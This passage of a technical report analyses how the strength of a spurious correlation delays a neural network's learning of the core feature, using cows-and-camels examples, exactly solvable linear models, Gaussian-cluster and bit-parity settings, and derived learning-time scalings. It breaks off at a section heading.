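# How the Strength of a Spurious Correlation Affects the Time Needed to Learn the Core Feature

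## The setting: a reliable feature, an easier cue and the examples that contradict it

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a property of the inputs and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Neural networks trained on such data often rely on that property, even when the inputs also contain a feature that always determines the label. Many networks eventually learn the reliable feature, but they take longer when the spurious property agrees with the label in more of the training examples. Measuring how this delay depends on the strength of the correlation requires a few definitions.

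### Cows, camels and a few exceptions

The standard illustration is a classifier that has to distinguish cows from camels. It goes back to Beery, Van Horn and Perona's *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which studied how well image classifiers work in unfamiliar surroundings. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) developed it into a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on these photographs lowers its training error with a shortcut, labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, and then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

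Suppose the background matches the animal in 90 of every 100 training photographs. (Arjovsky and colleagues use 80% and 90% as example rates for cow pictures from two different countries.) A rule based on the background then gets 90 right, and a rule based on the animal's shape gets all 100 right. The two rules give different answers only on the other 10, which show cows on sand and camels on grass.

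In general terms:

- The *core feature* determines the label, in training and at test time. Here it is the animal's shape. Some papers call it the invariant feature or the signal feature.
- The *spurious cue* is an easier feature that agrees with the label on most training examples but does not determine it. Here it is the background.
- The *agreement*, λ, is the share of training examples on which the cue agrees with the label. It runs from 0.5 (no correlation) to 1.
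- The *minority fraction*, ε = 1 − λ, is the share of training examples that contradict the cue.
- The *correlation*, ρ = 2λ − 1, is the ordinary statistical correlation between cue and label when both take the values +1 and −1 equally often.
- *Majority examples* are the training examples on which the cue agrees with the label, and *minority examples* are the ones on which it does not.

The assumption that the core feature is always right is the first condition that Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, set for what they call easy-to-learn tasks. If shape were only a noisy guide to the species, the background would add real information, and even the best possible classifier for the training data would use it. But when shape always identifies the species, a classifier can reach zero training error while ignoring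 the background. A classifier that still relies on the background must do so because of the training procedure.

"Easier" also has more than one definition. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measure it by how much computation gradient-based training needs to learn a feature. Other researchers use the amount of noise in the feature, or the number of straight segments a boundary needs to separate the classes. There is a fair amount of evidence that networks learn simple things first. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, cites work by Refinetti and colleagues in which networks learn differences between class averages first, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later the higher-order statistics. It also cites separate work in which networks fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle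 Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, propose a mechanism in which training moves from one saddle (a flat region of the loss, where progress nearly stops) to the next, and the early solutions are those that a few hidden units can express. *Position* adds that the underlying bias may simply be towards patterns that occur often in the data, and natural data may happen to be full of simple ones.

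The table gives the three quantities for the most common values of λ, along with the number of exceptions in a sample of 10,000.

| Agreement λ | Minority fraction ε | Correlation ρ | Minority examples per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 10 |

The value of ρ barely changes between the last two rows, while ε falls by a factor of ten. When agreement is nearly perfect, ε is therefore more informative than ρ, because very different training sets can all have a correlation close to one.

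The original papers differ in notation. Qiu and colleagues use λ as in the table, and Nagarajan and colleagues write p for the agreement. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) uses λ for the minority fraction, so a lower λ means a stronger correlation. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses ρ for the minority fraction. Everything below uses the table's notation.

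### Why a confident correct answer stops teaching

The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The classifier uses adjustable weights to compute a number f from the photograph, and the sign of f is its prediction. A loss function measures how badly f matches the true label. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

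The squared loss is ½(y − f)², where y is the label and f is the model's output, and an example moves the weights in proportion to its *residual*, y − f. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the *margin*, m = y·f, is positive when the prediction is correct and larger when the model is more confident in it. The corresponding residual has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the right label. LaBonte and Muthukumar write this size as a sigmoid function of the negative margin, and in their analysis it scales each example's gradient.

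The two losses behave differently on examples the model already gets right. Under squared loss, the residual is zero when the output equals the label, and if the output overshoots, the gradient update moves it back. Under logistic loss, the residual shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so a correct example always pushes the output slightly further in the same direction.

At the start of training, a network with logistic loss has outputs near 0, so every photograph has a residual of about 0.5. Suppose the network then learns only the background, and outputs +5 for grass and −5 for sand. A cow on grass now has a margin of 5 and a residual of about 0.0067. The photograph still shows the cow's shape, but it contributes almost nothing to the weight updates. A cow on sand has a margin of −5 and a residual of about 0.993, roughly 148 times as large. At λ = 0.99 there are 99 majority photographs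 for each exception, and their residuals add up to about 0.66, less than the exception's 0.993.

Majority examples increase the weight on the cue and minority examples decrease it, while both increase the weight on the core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues calculate the first updates for a linear classifier, when all the residuals are still about equal. The net change in the cue's weight is then proportional to λ − (1 − λ), which is ρ, so ρ determines how fast the classifier learns the cue at first. Later updates depend on the residuals, which stay large for much longer on the few minority examples.

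### When has a network learned the core feature?

A learning time is the time until some measure passes some threshold. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), a theoretical paper on networks that fit their training data long before they do well on new data, defines several such times, including the time until the weight on the core feature exceeds a level δ and the times until test accuracy and training accuracy each reach a chosen percentage. These times can be far apart. Some targets cannot be reached, so their learning times are infinite.

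Only very simple models have a single weight to read off. For networks, the most direct measure is accuracy on minority examples. A network that follows only the cue scores 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples. Its overall training accuracy is λ, so at λ = 0.999 it looks like a nearly perfect classifier.

Accuracy on minority examples is evidence of whether a network has learned the core feature only if those examples were held out of training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and fine-tuned a standard image network on it. Accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 100% on the training images but 60% on the test images. The network had fitted the minority examples it was trained on without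 learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

Qiu and colleagues use a second measure, the correlation between the network's predictions and the core feature on balanced data, where the cue agrees with the label half the time. A network that follows only the cue scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. They define learning time as the number of epochs until this core correlation reaches 0.95. That corresponds to 97.5% accuracy on balanced data, or to 95% on minority examples if the network makes no mistakes on majority examples.

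The third measure is a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the network, discards its final layer and fits a new linear classifier on the last hidden layer, again with balanced data. If the new classifier predicts the core feature well, the hidden layer already represents that feature, even if the network's own output doesn't use it. Qiu and colleagues call the result the decoded core correlation. It can be high while minority accuracy is still poor, and for networks pretrained on other images it is often high from the first epoch. Two papers can therefore seem to disagree about whether a network has learned the core feature only because they measured different layers.

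### Updates, epochs and examples

Training time can be measured in updates, examples seen or epochs. An update is one change of the weights. The number of examples seen is the number of updates times the batch size. An epoch is normally one pass through the dataset, but its length is a convention when the data never repeat. In the synthetic experiments of Qiu and colleagues, an epoch is 10,000 fresh examples in batches of 64, or about 156 updates. For Waterbirds, they set it at 500 images in batches of 32, or about 16 updates. LaBonte and Muthukumar run simulations with batches of 5,000, so 500 updates use 2.5 million examples, compared with 32,000 for batches of 64.

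For a fixed batch size, these measures of time are proportional to each other, so the choice between them does not affect how learning time scales with ε. It does affect comparisons between papers, as do the learning rate (the size of each step) and the optimizer. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, on the synthetic task of Qiu and colleagues. Models trained with Adam reached a markedly higher decoded core correlation, while those trained with SGD relied heavily on the cue.

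A bigger difference is whether examples repeat. In *online training* every batch is newly drawn, so minority examples keep arriving at rate ε and the network gains nothing by memorizing them. A *fixed dataset* of n examples contains only about εn minority examples, and the network sees the same ones on every pass. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background. That leaves about 240 minority examples, and Sagawa and colleagues report that only 56 of them are waterbirds on land. A network can memorize that many, and their residuals then vanish too.

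The size of a fixed dataset therefore matters separately from λ. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression and predict that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the amount of data grows. On their account, a network learns a complex feature only when the feature shortens the description of the labels by more than the length of its own description. Networks trained on their semi-synthetic benchmark changed features in the predicted order. Removing exceptions and adding ordinary examples both lower ε, and may give the same λ, but the first shrinks the dataset and the second enlarges it.

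### The question

Let T(ε) be the learning time when the core feature, the cue, the model, the optimizer and the threshold are all fixed. How does T(ε) grow as ε goes to 0?

A natural first guess is that the time needed to learn the core feature is proportional to 1/ε. If a network needed a fixed number k of exceptions to learn that feature, and learned nothing about it from the majority, online training would need about k/ε examples. Raising λ from 0.99 to 0.999 would then make learning take ten times as long.

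Both parts of that guess could be wrong. The number of exceptions needed might itself rise as the cue gets stronger, because the network becomes more confident in the cue and has more to unlearn. T(ε) would then grow faster than 1/ε. If it grew as 1/ε², for example, the same step would multiply it by a hundred. Alternatively, each exception might have a larger effect when exceptions are rare, because its residual is larger, and T(ε) would then grow more slowly. The majority examples also show the core feature, though their effect on the weights may be weak. If that effect is enough to teach the feature eventually, T(ε) levels off at a finite value, the time training would take with no exceptions.

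Experiments cannot always distinguish a very long delay from an infinite one. A run that ends with the core feature still unlearned gives only a lower bound on T(ε). Telling the two apart requires either longer training or a proof that longer training would not help.

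## Linear models that can be solved exactly

The simplest model in which T(ε) has an exact formula is a linear classifier with two inputs. One is the core feature, which here equals the label y, and the other is the cue z. Both are either +1 or −1. The output is f = c·y + s·z, where c and s are the weights on the core feature and the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues use a dataset with these inputs as an abstract version of the cows and camels example. Its four distinct points are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass.

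The margin y·f is c + s on majority examples, where z = y, and c − s on minority examples, where z = −y.

### Two margins that grow separately

Suppose both weights start at 0 and training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time t then corresponds to the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Write a for the majority margin c + s, and b for the minority margin c − s. Under squared loss the weights change at the rates

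dc/dt = λ(1 − a) + ε(1 − b)

ds/dt = λ(1 − a) − ε(1 − b)

Adding these two equations gives the rate for a, and subtracting them gives the rate for b:

da/dt = 2λ(1 − a), so a = 1 − exp(−2λt)

db/dt = 2ε(1 − b), so b = 1 − exp(−2εt)

The majority examples do not appear in the equation for b because each of them raises c and s by the same amount, which cancels in c − s. Only the minority examples, a share ε of the data, change the minority margin.

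The same cancellation works for other losses. Under the exponential loss, exp(−margin), the pull of an example is exp(−margin) instead of one minus the margin. The equations become da/dt = 2λ·exp(−a) and db/dt = 2ε·exp(−b), with the solutions

a = ln(1 + 2λt) and b = ln(1 + 2εt)

Logistic loss gives an implicit solution, b + exp(b) = 1 + 2εt.

In all three cases, b depends only on the product εt, so the time to reach any fixed minority margin is proportional to 1/ε. Under exponential loss, a minority margin of 1 takes (e − 1)/(2ε), or about 0.86/ε. That is 8.6 time units at ε = 0.1, 86 at ε = 0.01 and 859 at ε = 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.01, 859 time units is 85,900 updates. The same margin takes about 1.36/ε under logistic loss, and a margin of one half takes about 0.35/ε under squared loss. The majority margin, by contrast, reaches 1 under exponential loss in less than one time unit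 at all three values of ε.

So the first guess of k/ε is right for this model. The majority examples contribute nothing to the minority margin, and a stronger cue does not increase the number of exceptions needed.

Raising the learning rate cannot remove the delay either, because under squared loss with full-batch updates, the majority margin diverges once the learning rate exceeds 1/λ. At λ = 0.999, an update within that limit closes at most about 0.2% of the remaining gap in the minority margin.

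Nagarajan and colleagues derive the exponential and logistic solutions in the proofs of their Theorems 5 and 6. The squared-loss solution is derived here using only standard linear differential equations. Its two rates, 2λ and 2ε, are the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) uses a related quantity to study the final regression solution rather than the time taken to reach it. It links the strength of the correlation to the smallest eigenvalue of a Schur complement, which measures the variance left in one set of features once the other is known. In the two-input model, this leftover variance is 1 − ρ² = 4λε, so it also shrinks in proportion to ε.

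### A larger cue and a threshold in accuracy

In the model so far, the minority margin is positive from the first update, even at λ = 0.999, so the classifier is less confident about a cow on sand but never misclassifies it. The model reproduces the familiar failure, in which a network misclassifies the exceptions, only if the cue is easier to learn than the core feature as well as common.

In a linear model, the obvious way to make a cue easier is to make it larger. Let the second input be B·z instead of z, with B above 1. The gradient on the cue's weight then grows by a factor of B, and so does the effect of that weight on the output. The cue's contribution to the output therefore responds B² times as strongly. Write g for the pull of a majority example and h for the pull of a minority example. The minority margin now changes at the rate

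db/dt = (1 − B²)·λ·g + (1 + B²)·ε·h

At the start, g and h are equal and the rate is proportional to 1 − B²(2λ − 1), so minority examples are misclassified at first only if B²(2λ − 1) exceeds 1.

For B = 2, the threshold lies at λ = 0.625. Under squared loss, the initial slope of the minority margin is +0.2 at λ = 0.6 and −0.2 at λ = 0.65, so minority accuracy just after the start is 100% at the first value and 0% at the second. Between these values, the slower of the two rates at which the errors decay falls only from 0.95 to 0.88. A plot of early minority accuracy against λ would show a sharp transition because accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin.

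Under squared loss with B = 2, the misclassification ends when the minority margin becomes positive again, after about 1.5 time units at ε = 0.1, 15 at ε = 0.01 and 147 at ε = 0.001. This time is again proportional to 1/ε. When exceptions are rare, the margin first drops to about (1 − B²)/(1 + B²), which is −0.6 for B = 2, and then recovers at a rate of about 4B²ε/(1 + B²). That rate is 2ε for B = 1 and approaches 4ε for a very large cue. In this model, a larger cue therefore makes the recovery start from a lower point but does not slow it.

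*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives a counterpart to this threshold for very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network behaves like a linear model with a fixed measure of similarity between examples. If the core feature has strength β_c and the cue has strength β_s, the core part of the output initially grows at the rate β_c/2 and the cue part at β_s(2λ − 1)/2. When β_s(2λ − 1) exceeds β_c, there is a period after the start of training in which the expected margin is positive on majority examples and negative on minority examples. Setting β_c = 1 and β_s = B² gives the condition above. The theorem proves that this period exists but does not give its length. The durations above are this report's own calculations for the two-input model.

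Fazla and Hashemi also let the strengths of the cue and the core feature vary from one example to the next. A minority example's loss then rises at first only if its cue is strong enough relative to its core feature, and the threshold depends on the dataset's averages. The loss can therefore rise at first on some minority examples and not on others. In real data, a background may be vivid in one photograph and faint in another, so the jump in accuracy should be spread over a range of λ.

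In the two-input model the effect of B is temporary. The max-margin classifier, which has the largest possible smallest margin for a given size of weights, puts no weight on the cue whatever the value of B, and training on exponential or logistic loss converges to its direction. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found a compatible result in trained models in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They made a less predictive feature up to 64 times larger than a more predictive one, and compared each model's reliance on it with that of an optimal classifier. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias towards the larger feature. They also proved, using a kernel approximation, that size creates this bias in ReLU networks but not in linear ones. The comparison with the two-input model is loose because their core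 feature was right only 90% of the time.

Even a linear model can keep relying on the cue if it can use other inputs to fit the examples where the cue is wrong. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added 298 inputs of pure noise to the same two features, with B = 10. They trained the model on 1,000 examples with λ = 0.9 and tested it on data where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 epochs, the model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was still below 40%. It had used the noise to fit the roughly 100 training examples where the cue disagreed with the label.

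Puli and colleagues prove that with few enough exceptions, a large enough cue and enough noise inputs, the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the core feature, so more training does not necessarily correct a model's reliance on the cue. The 1/ε law therefore requires the core feature to be the only way to classify the exceptions correctly, which is a strong assumption for a finite training set.

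Scaling is also only one way to make a cue easier to learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar instead make the core feature nonlinear, so the two features interact in ways no linear model can reproduce.

### When the criterion is the ratio of cue to core

Under exponential or logistic loss, all margins keep growing, so a classifier can reach a comfortable margin on minority examples while the cue still contributes a large share of its output. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore study the ratio of the cue's contribution to the core feature's, which is a sensible alternative to a fixed margin as the threshold.

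Their theorem covers more than the four-point dataset. The core feature may have many dimensions, provided its values are distributed in the same way among majority and minority examples. That condition isolates what they call statistical skew, the effect of sheer frequency, from geometric skew, which depends on how hard the few minority examples are to fit. For gradient flow on the exponential loss from zero weights, they show that

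- the ratio is at most of order ln(λ/ε)/ln t;
- the ratio is at least of order ln[(1 + λ)/(1 + √(λε))]/ln t.

The upper bound arises because majority and minority examples push the cue's weight in opposite directions, and these pushes cancel when the cue's contribution equals ½·ln(λ/ε). The contribution can approach that level but never exceed it. The core feature's contribution grows roughly like ln t, so the ratio must eventually fall, though very slowly. At λ = 0.5, where there is no correlation, both bounds are zero.

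As λ goes to 1, the two bounds separate. The numerator of the upper bound grows without limit, from 2.2 at λ = 0.9 to 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, while the numerator of the lower bound tends to ln 2, about 0.69. (In the full version of the theorem, this limit depends on the size of the cue and the spread of the margins but is still finite.) For a given ratio, solving the upper bound for t shows that T(ε) is at most some power of λ/ε, while solving the lower bound gives a minimum time that hardly depends on ε once ε is small. The theorem therefore proves that the ratio falls slowly, but it does not determine how much longer the fall takes when the exceptions become rarer.

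For the four-point dataset the exact solution answers this. In Appendix B of their paper, Nagarajan and colleagues bound the ratio for both losses in the case B = 1. Under exponential loss, Theorem 5 places it between ln[(1 + 2λ)/(3 − 2λ)]/ln(1 + 3t), for t of at least 1, and ln(λ/ε)/ln(1 + 2t). Theorem 6 gives bounds of the same kind for logistic loss at large t. (Its printed upper bound has the fraction λ/ε upside down.) But the proof of Theorem 5 contains something more useful than the bounds, namely the ratio itself:

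r = [ln(1 + 2λt) − ln(1 + 2εt)] / [ln(1 + 2λt) + ln(1 + 2εt)]

The ratio starts at ρ and falls. When 2εt is much larger than 1 and λ is close to 1, the equation simplifies to 2r·ln(2t) ≈ (1 + r)·ln(1/ε). The time needed to bring the ratio down to r is therefore of order 1/ε to the power (1 + r)/(2r). We derived this power law from the published solution. The exponent is 1.5 for r = 1/2, 2 for r = 1/3, 3 for r = 1/5 and 5.5 for r = 1/10.

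The table gives exact times, also calculated here, under exponential loss with B = 1. The last column shows how each time grows as ε becomes small.

| Criterion | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core weight reaches 1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | levels off |
| Minority margin reaches 1 | 8.6 | 86 | 859 | 1/ε |
| Cue-to-core ratio falls to 1/2 | 6.9 | 421 | 15,000 | 1/ε^1.5 |
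| Cue-to-core ratio falls to 1/3 | 35 | 4,850 | 498,500 | 1/ε² |
| Cue-to-core ratio falls to 1/5 | 391 | 490,000 | 499 million | 1/ε³ |

All five rows describe the same classifier on the same data. The core weight levels off because majority examples raise it too, so it needs no exceptions to reach 1. (The case with no exceptions at all is discussed later.) Researchers who reported only this weight would conclude that the correlation hardly delays learning, while those who required a ratio of one fifth would find a delay longer than any practical training run.

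Which row matters depends on how strong the cue will be at test time. The classifier gets a minority example wrong when the cue contributes more than the core feature. With a ratio of one fifth, this requires a cue more than five times as large as in training. If backgrounds at test time are no more vivid than those in the training photographs, any ratio below 1 is enough for correct answers. The extra robustness measured in the lower rows matters only if the cue can become much stronger.

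The steep exponents also depend on the loss. Under exponential loss, the cue's weight rises towards ½·ln(λ/ε) and stays there, so its ratio to the core weight falls only because the core weight keeps growing logarithmically. Under squared loss, the cue's weight rises towards one half and then decays to zero at rate 2ε. The time to reach a ratio r is then ln[(1 + r)/(2r)]/(2ε) when ε is small, which is proportional to 1/ε for every r. At ε = 0.001, reaching a ratio of one fifth takes about 549 time units, compared with 499 million under exponential loss.

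Nagarajan and colleagues also saw the slow fall in a simulation. They trained a linear classifier on 2,048 of these points with logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.001, and measured the cue's share of the total weight. Even after long training, the share seemed to settle at a level that rose with λ, although in theory it goes to zero. A slow decline like this could easily be mistaken for a permanent bias. When they duplicated majority examples, neural networks also relied more on the cue, so the effect of frequency is not confined to linear models.

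### Online training on Gaussian clusters

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) solves a linear model in which examples vary, unlike the two-input model, where every cow has the same shape. Each input is a point in d-dimensional space, drawn from one of two round Gaussian clouds centred on opposite sides of the origin. Points are labelled positive on one side of the plane perpendicular to a fixed direction, called the teacher, and negative on the other. In the paper's spurious-correlation case, the two clouds are equally common, have the same spread and share a teacher. The teacher leans slightly towards the line between the centres, so most points in one cloud are positive and most points in the other are negative. Cloud membership is the spurious cue, and the teacher's direction is the core feature.

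The classifier trains online with squared loss and a batch size of one. Jain and colleagues prove that as d grows, its alignment with each direction follows a fixed curve that they can write down, where time is the number of examples divided by d. Simulations at d = 1,000 match the curves closely.

The classifier aligns with the cue over a time of 1/(η(v + Δ)) and with the teacher over a time of 1/(ηΔ), where v is the squared distance of each cloud's centre from the origin (in the model's rescaled units), Δ is the variance of each cloud and η is the learning-rate constant. In the paper's main example, v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, and the cue alone classifies 90% of the points correctly. The timescale is then about 0.12 for the cue and 20 for the core feature, which is 161 times as long. The classifier first aligns almost fully with the cue, and later turns away from it towards the teacher.

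The share of examples in each cloud affects these rates only if the clouds have different variances. Δ then becomes the average of the two variances, weighted by the shares. With equal variances, drawing 90% of the points from one cloud instead of 50% leaves both timescales unchanged. The shares do affect the final classifier, so they should matter late in training. In experiments on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs), Jain and colleagues assigned the image classes to two groups, and the curves for different group shares almost coincided for most of training.

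These shares differ from the minority fraction because each cloud contains both majority and minority examples. In this model, ε depends on how far the teacher leans towards the line between the centres, relative to the spread of the clouds. Increasing the lean lowers ε without changing either timescale. Tightening the clouds lowers ε and lengthens the core timescale, but only by a factor of about 5.8 as ε falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Both results are derived here from the model's formulas. In the two-input model, the same reduction in ε multiplies the learning time by 100.

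The difference comes from the covariance of the inputs, which determines how fast the weights converge under squared loss. The labels only determine their final values. In the two-input model, the core feature and the cue become nearly identical as ε shrinks, so the direction that separates them has very little variance. In the Gaussian model, the points in each cloud still vary along the core direction by Δ, however rare the exceptions are.

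A short timescale does not guarantee that the classifier learns the exceptions. Its linear output cannot match labels of ±1 exactly on spread-out points, so the best fit under squared loss keeps some weight on the cue. In the 90% example, a calculation made here from the published formulas gives a final classifier that has a cosine similarity of about 0.997 to the teacher but classifies only about 12% of the minority examples correctly. The clouds are so far apart that a small tilt towards the cue outweighs the core feature on most minority examples. If the teacher leans far enough to lower ε to 0.001, the final classifier gets practically none of them right. Measured by minority accuracy, the learning time is then infinite, even though the timescale for aligning with the teacher has not changed.

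## How a cue that has been learned weakens the gradient toward the core feature

The linear models above receive the core feature as an input, but a neural network usually has to construct it from raw inputs such as pixels. This takes much of training, and until it is done, the speed of learning depends on the strength of the gradient toward the core feature. Qiu and colleagues calculated this gradient at the start of training and again after the network had learned the cue, using data in which the core feature and the cue are both combinations of bits.

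### Two parities in a string of bits

The *parity* of a group of bits, each +1 or −1, is their product, which is +1 when the number of −1s is even. Flipping any one bit reverses the parity, so a model that uses all but one of the bits predicts it no better than chance. The computation needed for gradient-based training grows exponentially with the number of bits in the group, so Qiu and colleagues can set the difficulty of each feature by choosing how many bits it uses.

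Each input in their dataset is a string of n bits. The label is the parity of c of these bits, which is the core feature. The cue is the parity of s other bits, with s smaller than c, and the remaining bits are irrelevant. Each example is drawn at random, with probability λ from the strings on which the two parities agree and otherwise from those on which they disagree. In a typical run, c is 10, s is 4 and λ is 0.9.

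Qiu and colleagues prove that this dataset is equivalent to a mixture of completely random strings, where the two parities are unrelated, and strings where the parities always agree. The random strings make up a share 2ε of the examples, and the rest make up the remaining share ρ. At λ = 0.9, these shares are 20% and 80%.

### The first gradients

The network in their analysis has one hidden layer of ReLU units and uses logistic loss. Its output is 0 on every input at the start, so all examples have a residual of ½. To find the core feature, the network needs a gradient on the core bits that differs from the gradient on the irrelevant bits. For a suitable set of hidden units, the size of this difference is

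½·[ξ(c − 1) − ξ(c + 1)] for a core bit

(λ − ½)·[ξ(s − 1) − ξ(s + 1)] for a cue bit

Here ξ(k) is the correlation between the parity of k bits and the majority vote of all n bits. The majority vote appears because a hidden unit with equal weights on all the bits is active when most of them are +1. Each bit added to the parity shrinks ξ by a factor of roughly √n, so a simpler cue has a far larger initial gradient.

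The formula for a core bit does not contain λ. Majority and minority examples have the same residual at this point and push toward the core feature in the same direction, so their proportions don't matter. The full gradient on a core bit also has a term that depends on λ, but the irrelevant bits have the same term, so it doesn't help the network distinguish core bits from irrelevant ones. The formula for a cue bit contains λ − ½, which is half of ρ, so the cue's first updates are proportional to ρ, as in a linear classifier.

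For 21-bit strings with a two-bit cue and a four-bit core feature, the exact values of ξ give a difference at λ = 0.9 that is about 14 times as large for a cue bit as for a core bit. The two differences are equal at λ ≈ 0.53. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such a threshold is one reason their measured learning times hardly change until the correlation is fairly strong. But the threshold in this example is barely above the no-correlation level, so the explanation seems to work only for cues that are nearly as complex as the core feature.

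Parities are an extreme case, since no single bit is correlated with the label. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, studied features that a linear model can detect. Each input is the sum of a core vector, a cue vector and Gaussian noise, and the network has two layers and is trained with squared loss. Hu and colleagues had shown that such a network at first behaves almost like a linear model. Yang and colleagues use this result to prove that, during this early phase, each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the number of steps. With two equally common classes and two values of the cue, the core feature's contribution grows at a rate proportional to the squared length of the core vector, regardless of the correlation ρ, and the cue's grows at a rate proportional to ρ times the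 squared length of the cue vector. The ratio of the cue's rate to the core feature's is B²ρ, as in the two-input linear model.

This early growth cannot explain a long delay. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.999 makes exceptions a hundred times rarer, but the cue's contribution grows only about 25% faster and the core feature's growth does not change. The effect of ε must therefore come later in training.

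Yang and colleagues have a theorem about a later point, when the nearly linear phase of training has converged. If the minority examples are few enough, the core feature's contribution on majority examples is then at most about √2 times R_s/R_c, where R_s and R_c are the noise-to-signal ratios of the cue and the core feature. A cue with a tenth of the core feature's ratio would limit that contribution to about 0.14 for a label of 1. The theorem gives no learning time, but it describes a network that has learned the cue and very little else. In their experiment with coloured digits, the output of a small convolutional network depended almost entirely on colour for the first two epochs.

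### What is left once the network has learned the cue

Qiu and colleagues show that if the network's output depends only on the cue, the output that minimizes logistic loss is ln(λ/ε) times the cue. The network then assigns a probability of exactly λ to the cue being right, so it is well calibrated.

The residuals follow directly. A majority example has a margin of ln(λ/ε), so its residual is 1/(1 + λ/ε), which equals ε. A minority example has a margin of −ln(λ/ε), and its residual is λ. Weighting each residual by the share of examples that have it gives

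majority: λ × ε

minority: ε × λ

total: 2λε

Without a correlation, the best output based on the cue is 0, so every residual is ½ and the total is also ½. The core gradient has therefore fallen to 2λε/½ = 4λε times its value without the correlation. Since ε = 1 − λ, this is the factor 4λ(1 − λ) that Qiu and colleagues derive.

Once the cue has been learned, majority and minority examples contribute equally to the remaining gradient toward the core feature. The cue's output stops changing at its best value, where the majority examples pushing it up exactly balance the minority examples pushing it down. Both groups push toward the core feature, so their equal contributions add together. At λ = 0.99, 99 majority examples with a residual of 0.01 each have the same total effect as one minority example with a residual of 0.99.

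The proof also shows that, because the two groups now have equal total weight, the gradient on the rest of the network is 4λε times the gradient on a balanced dataset. This part, which has not yet learned anything, therefore trains as if there were no spurious correlation, but more slowly.

| Agreement λ | Best output for the cue | Core gradient left, 4λε | Slowdown, 1/(4λε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
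| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.040 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.0040 | 250 |

When exceptions are rare, the slowdown is close to 1/(4ε). The 4 arises because each exception has a residual near 1, twice its initial value, and the majority examples double the total gradient again. The simple guess of k/ε has the right form, but it rested on two wrong assumptions, that an exception's contribution to the gradient stays constant and that the majority contributes nothing. In the table, the slowdown at λ = 0.9 is only a factor of 2.8, which is small compared with the usual variation between tasks and learning rates, so an experiment that stops there could miss the effect.

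### How the slowdown eases

The factor 4λε applies when the network has learned nothing about the core feature. Qiu and colleagues also give a more general ratio. Let γ_c be the core feature's contribution to the margin, γ_s the best contribution from the cue given γ_c, and r(m) = 1/(1 + e^m) the residual at margin m. Relative to training without the correlation, the core gradient is then

2λ·r(γ_c + γ_s) / r(γ_c)

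The numerator is twice the majority's contribution, because the minority's is still equal to it. At γ_c = 0, the ratio is 4λε.

Qiu and colleagues evaluate this ratio numerically. Solving for γ_s gives a closed form (this step is new here):

4λε·(1 + e^γ_c) / (1 + √(ρ² + 4λε·e^(2γ_c)))

As γ_c grows, the ratio rises from 4λε towards 2√(λε). The slowdown therefore falls from 25 towards 5 at λ = 0.99, and from 250 towards 16 at λ = 0.999. When the core feature begins to outweigh the cue, so that minority examples are classified correctly, the slowdown has already fallen to about 7 and 22, respectively.

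By γ_c = 1, the slowdown has already fallen to about 14 at λ = 0.99 and 135 at λ = 0.999. This drop does not change the overall growth of T(ε) much, because a network learning a parity spends most of its training with γ_c near zero, when the full slowdown applies.

The closed form also shows that, under Qiu and colleagues' own loss formula, the cue's best contribution falls only to ½·ln(λ/ε), half its original value, as γ_c grows without limit, rather than to zero as they write. This equals the cue's upper limit in the linear model under exponential loss. The correction strengthens their explanation of why networks in their experiments kept the cue in their hidden layers long after learning the core feature.

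### Two pathways under squared loss

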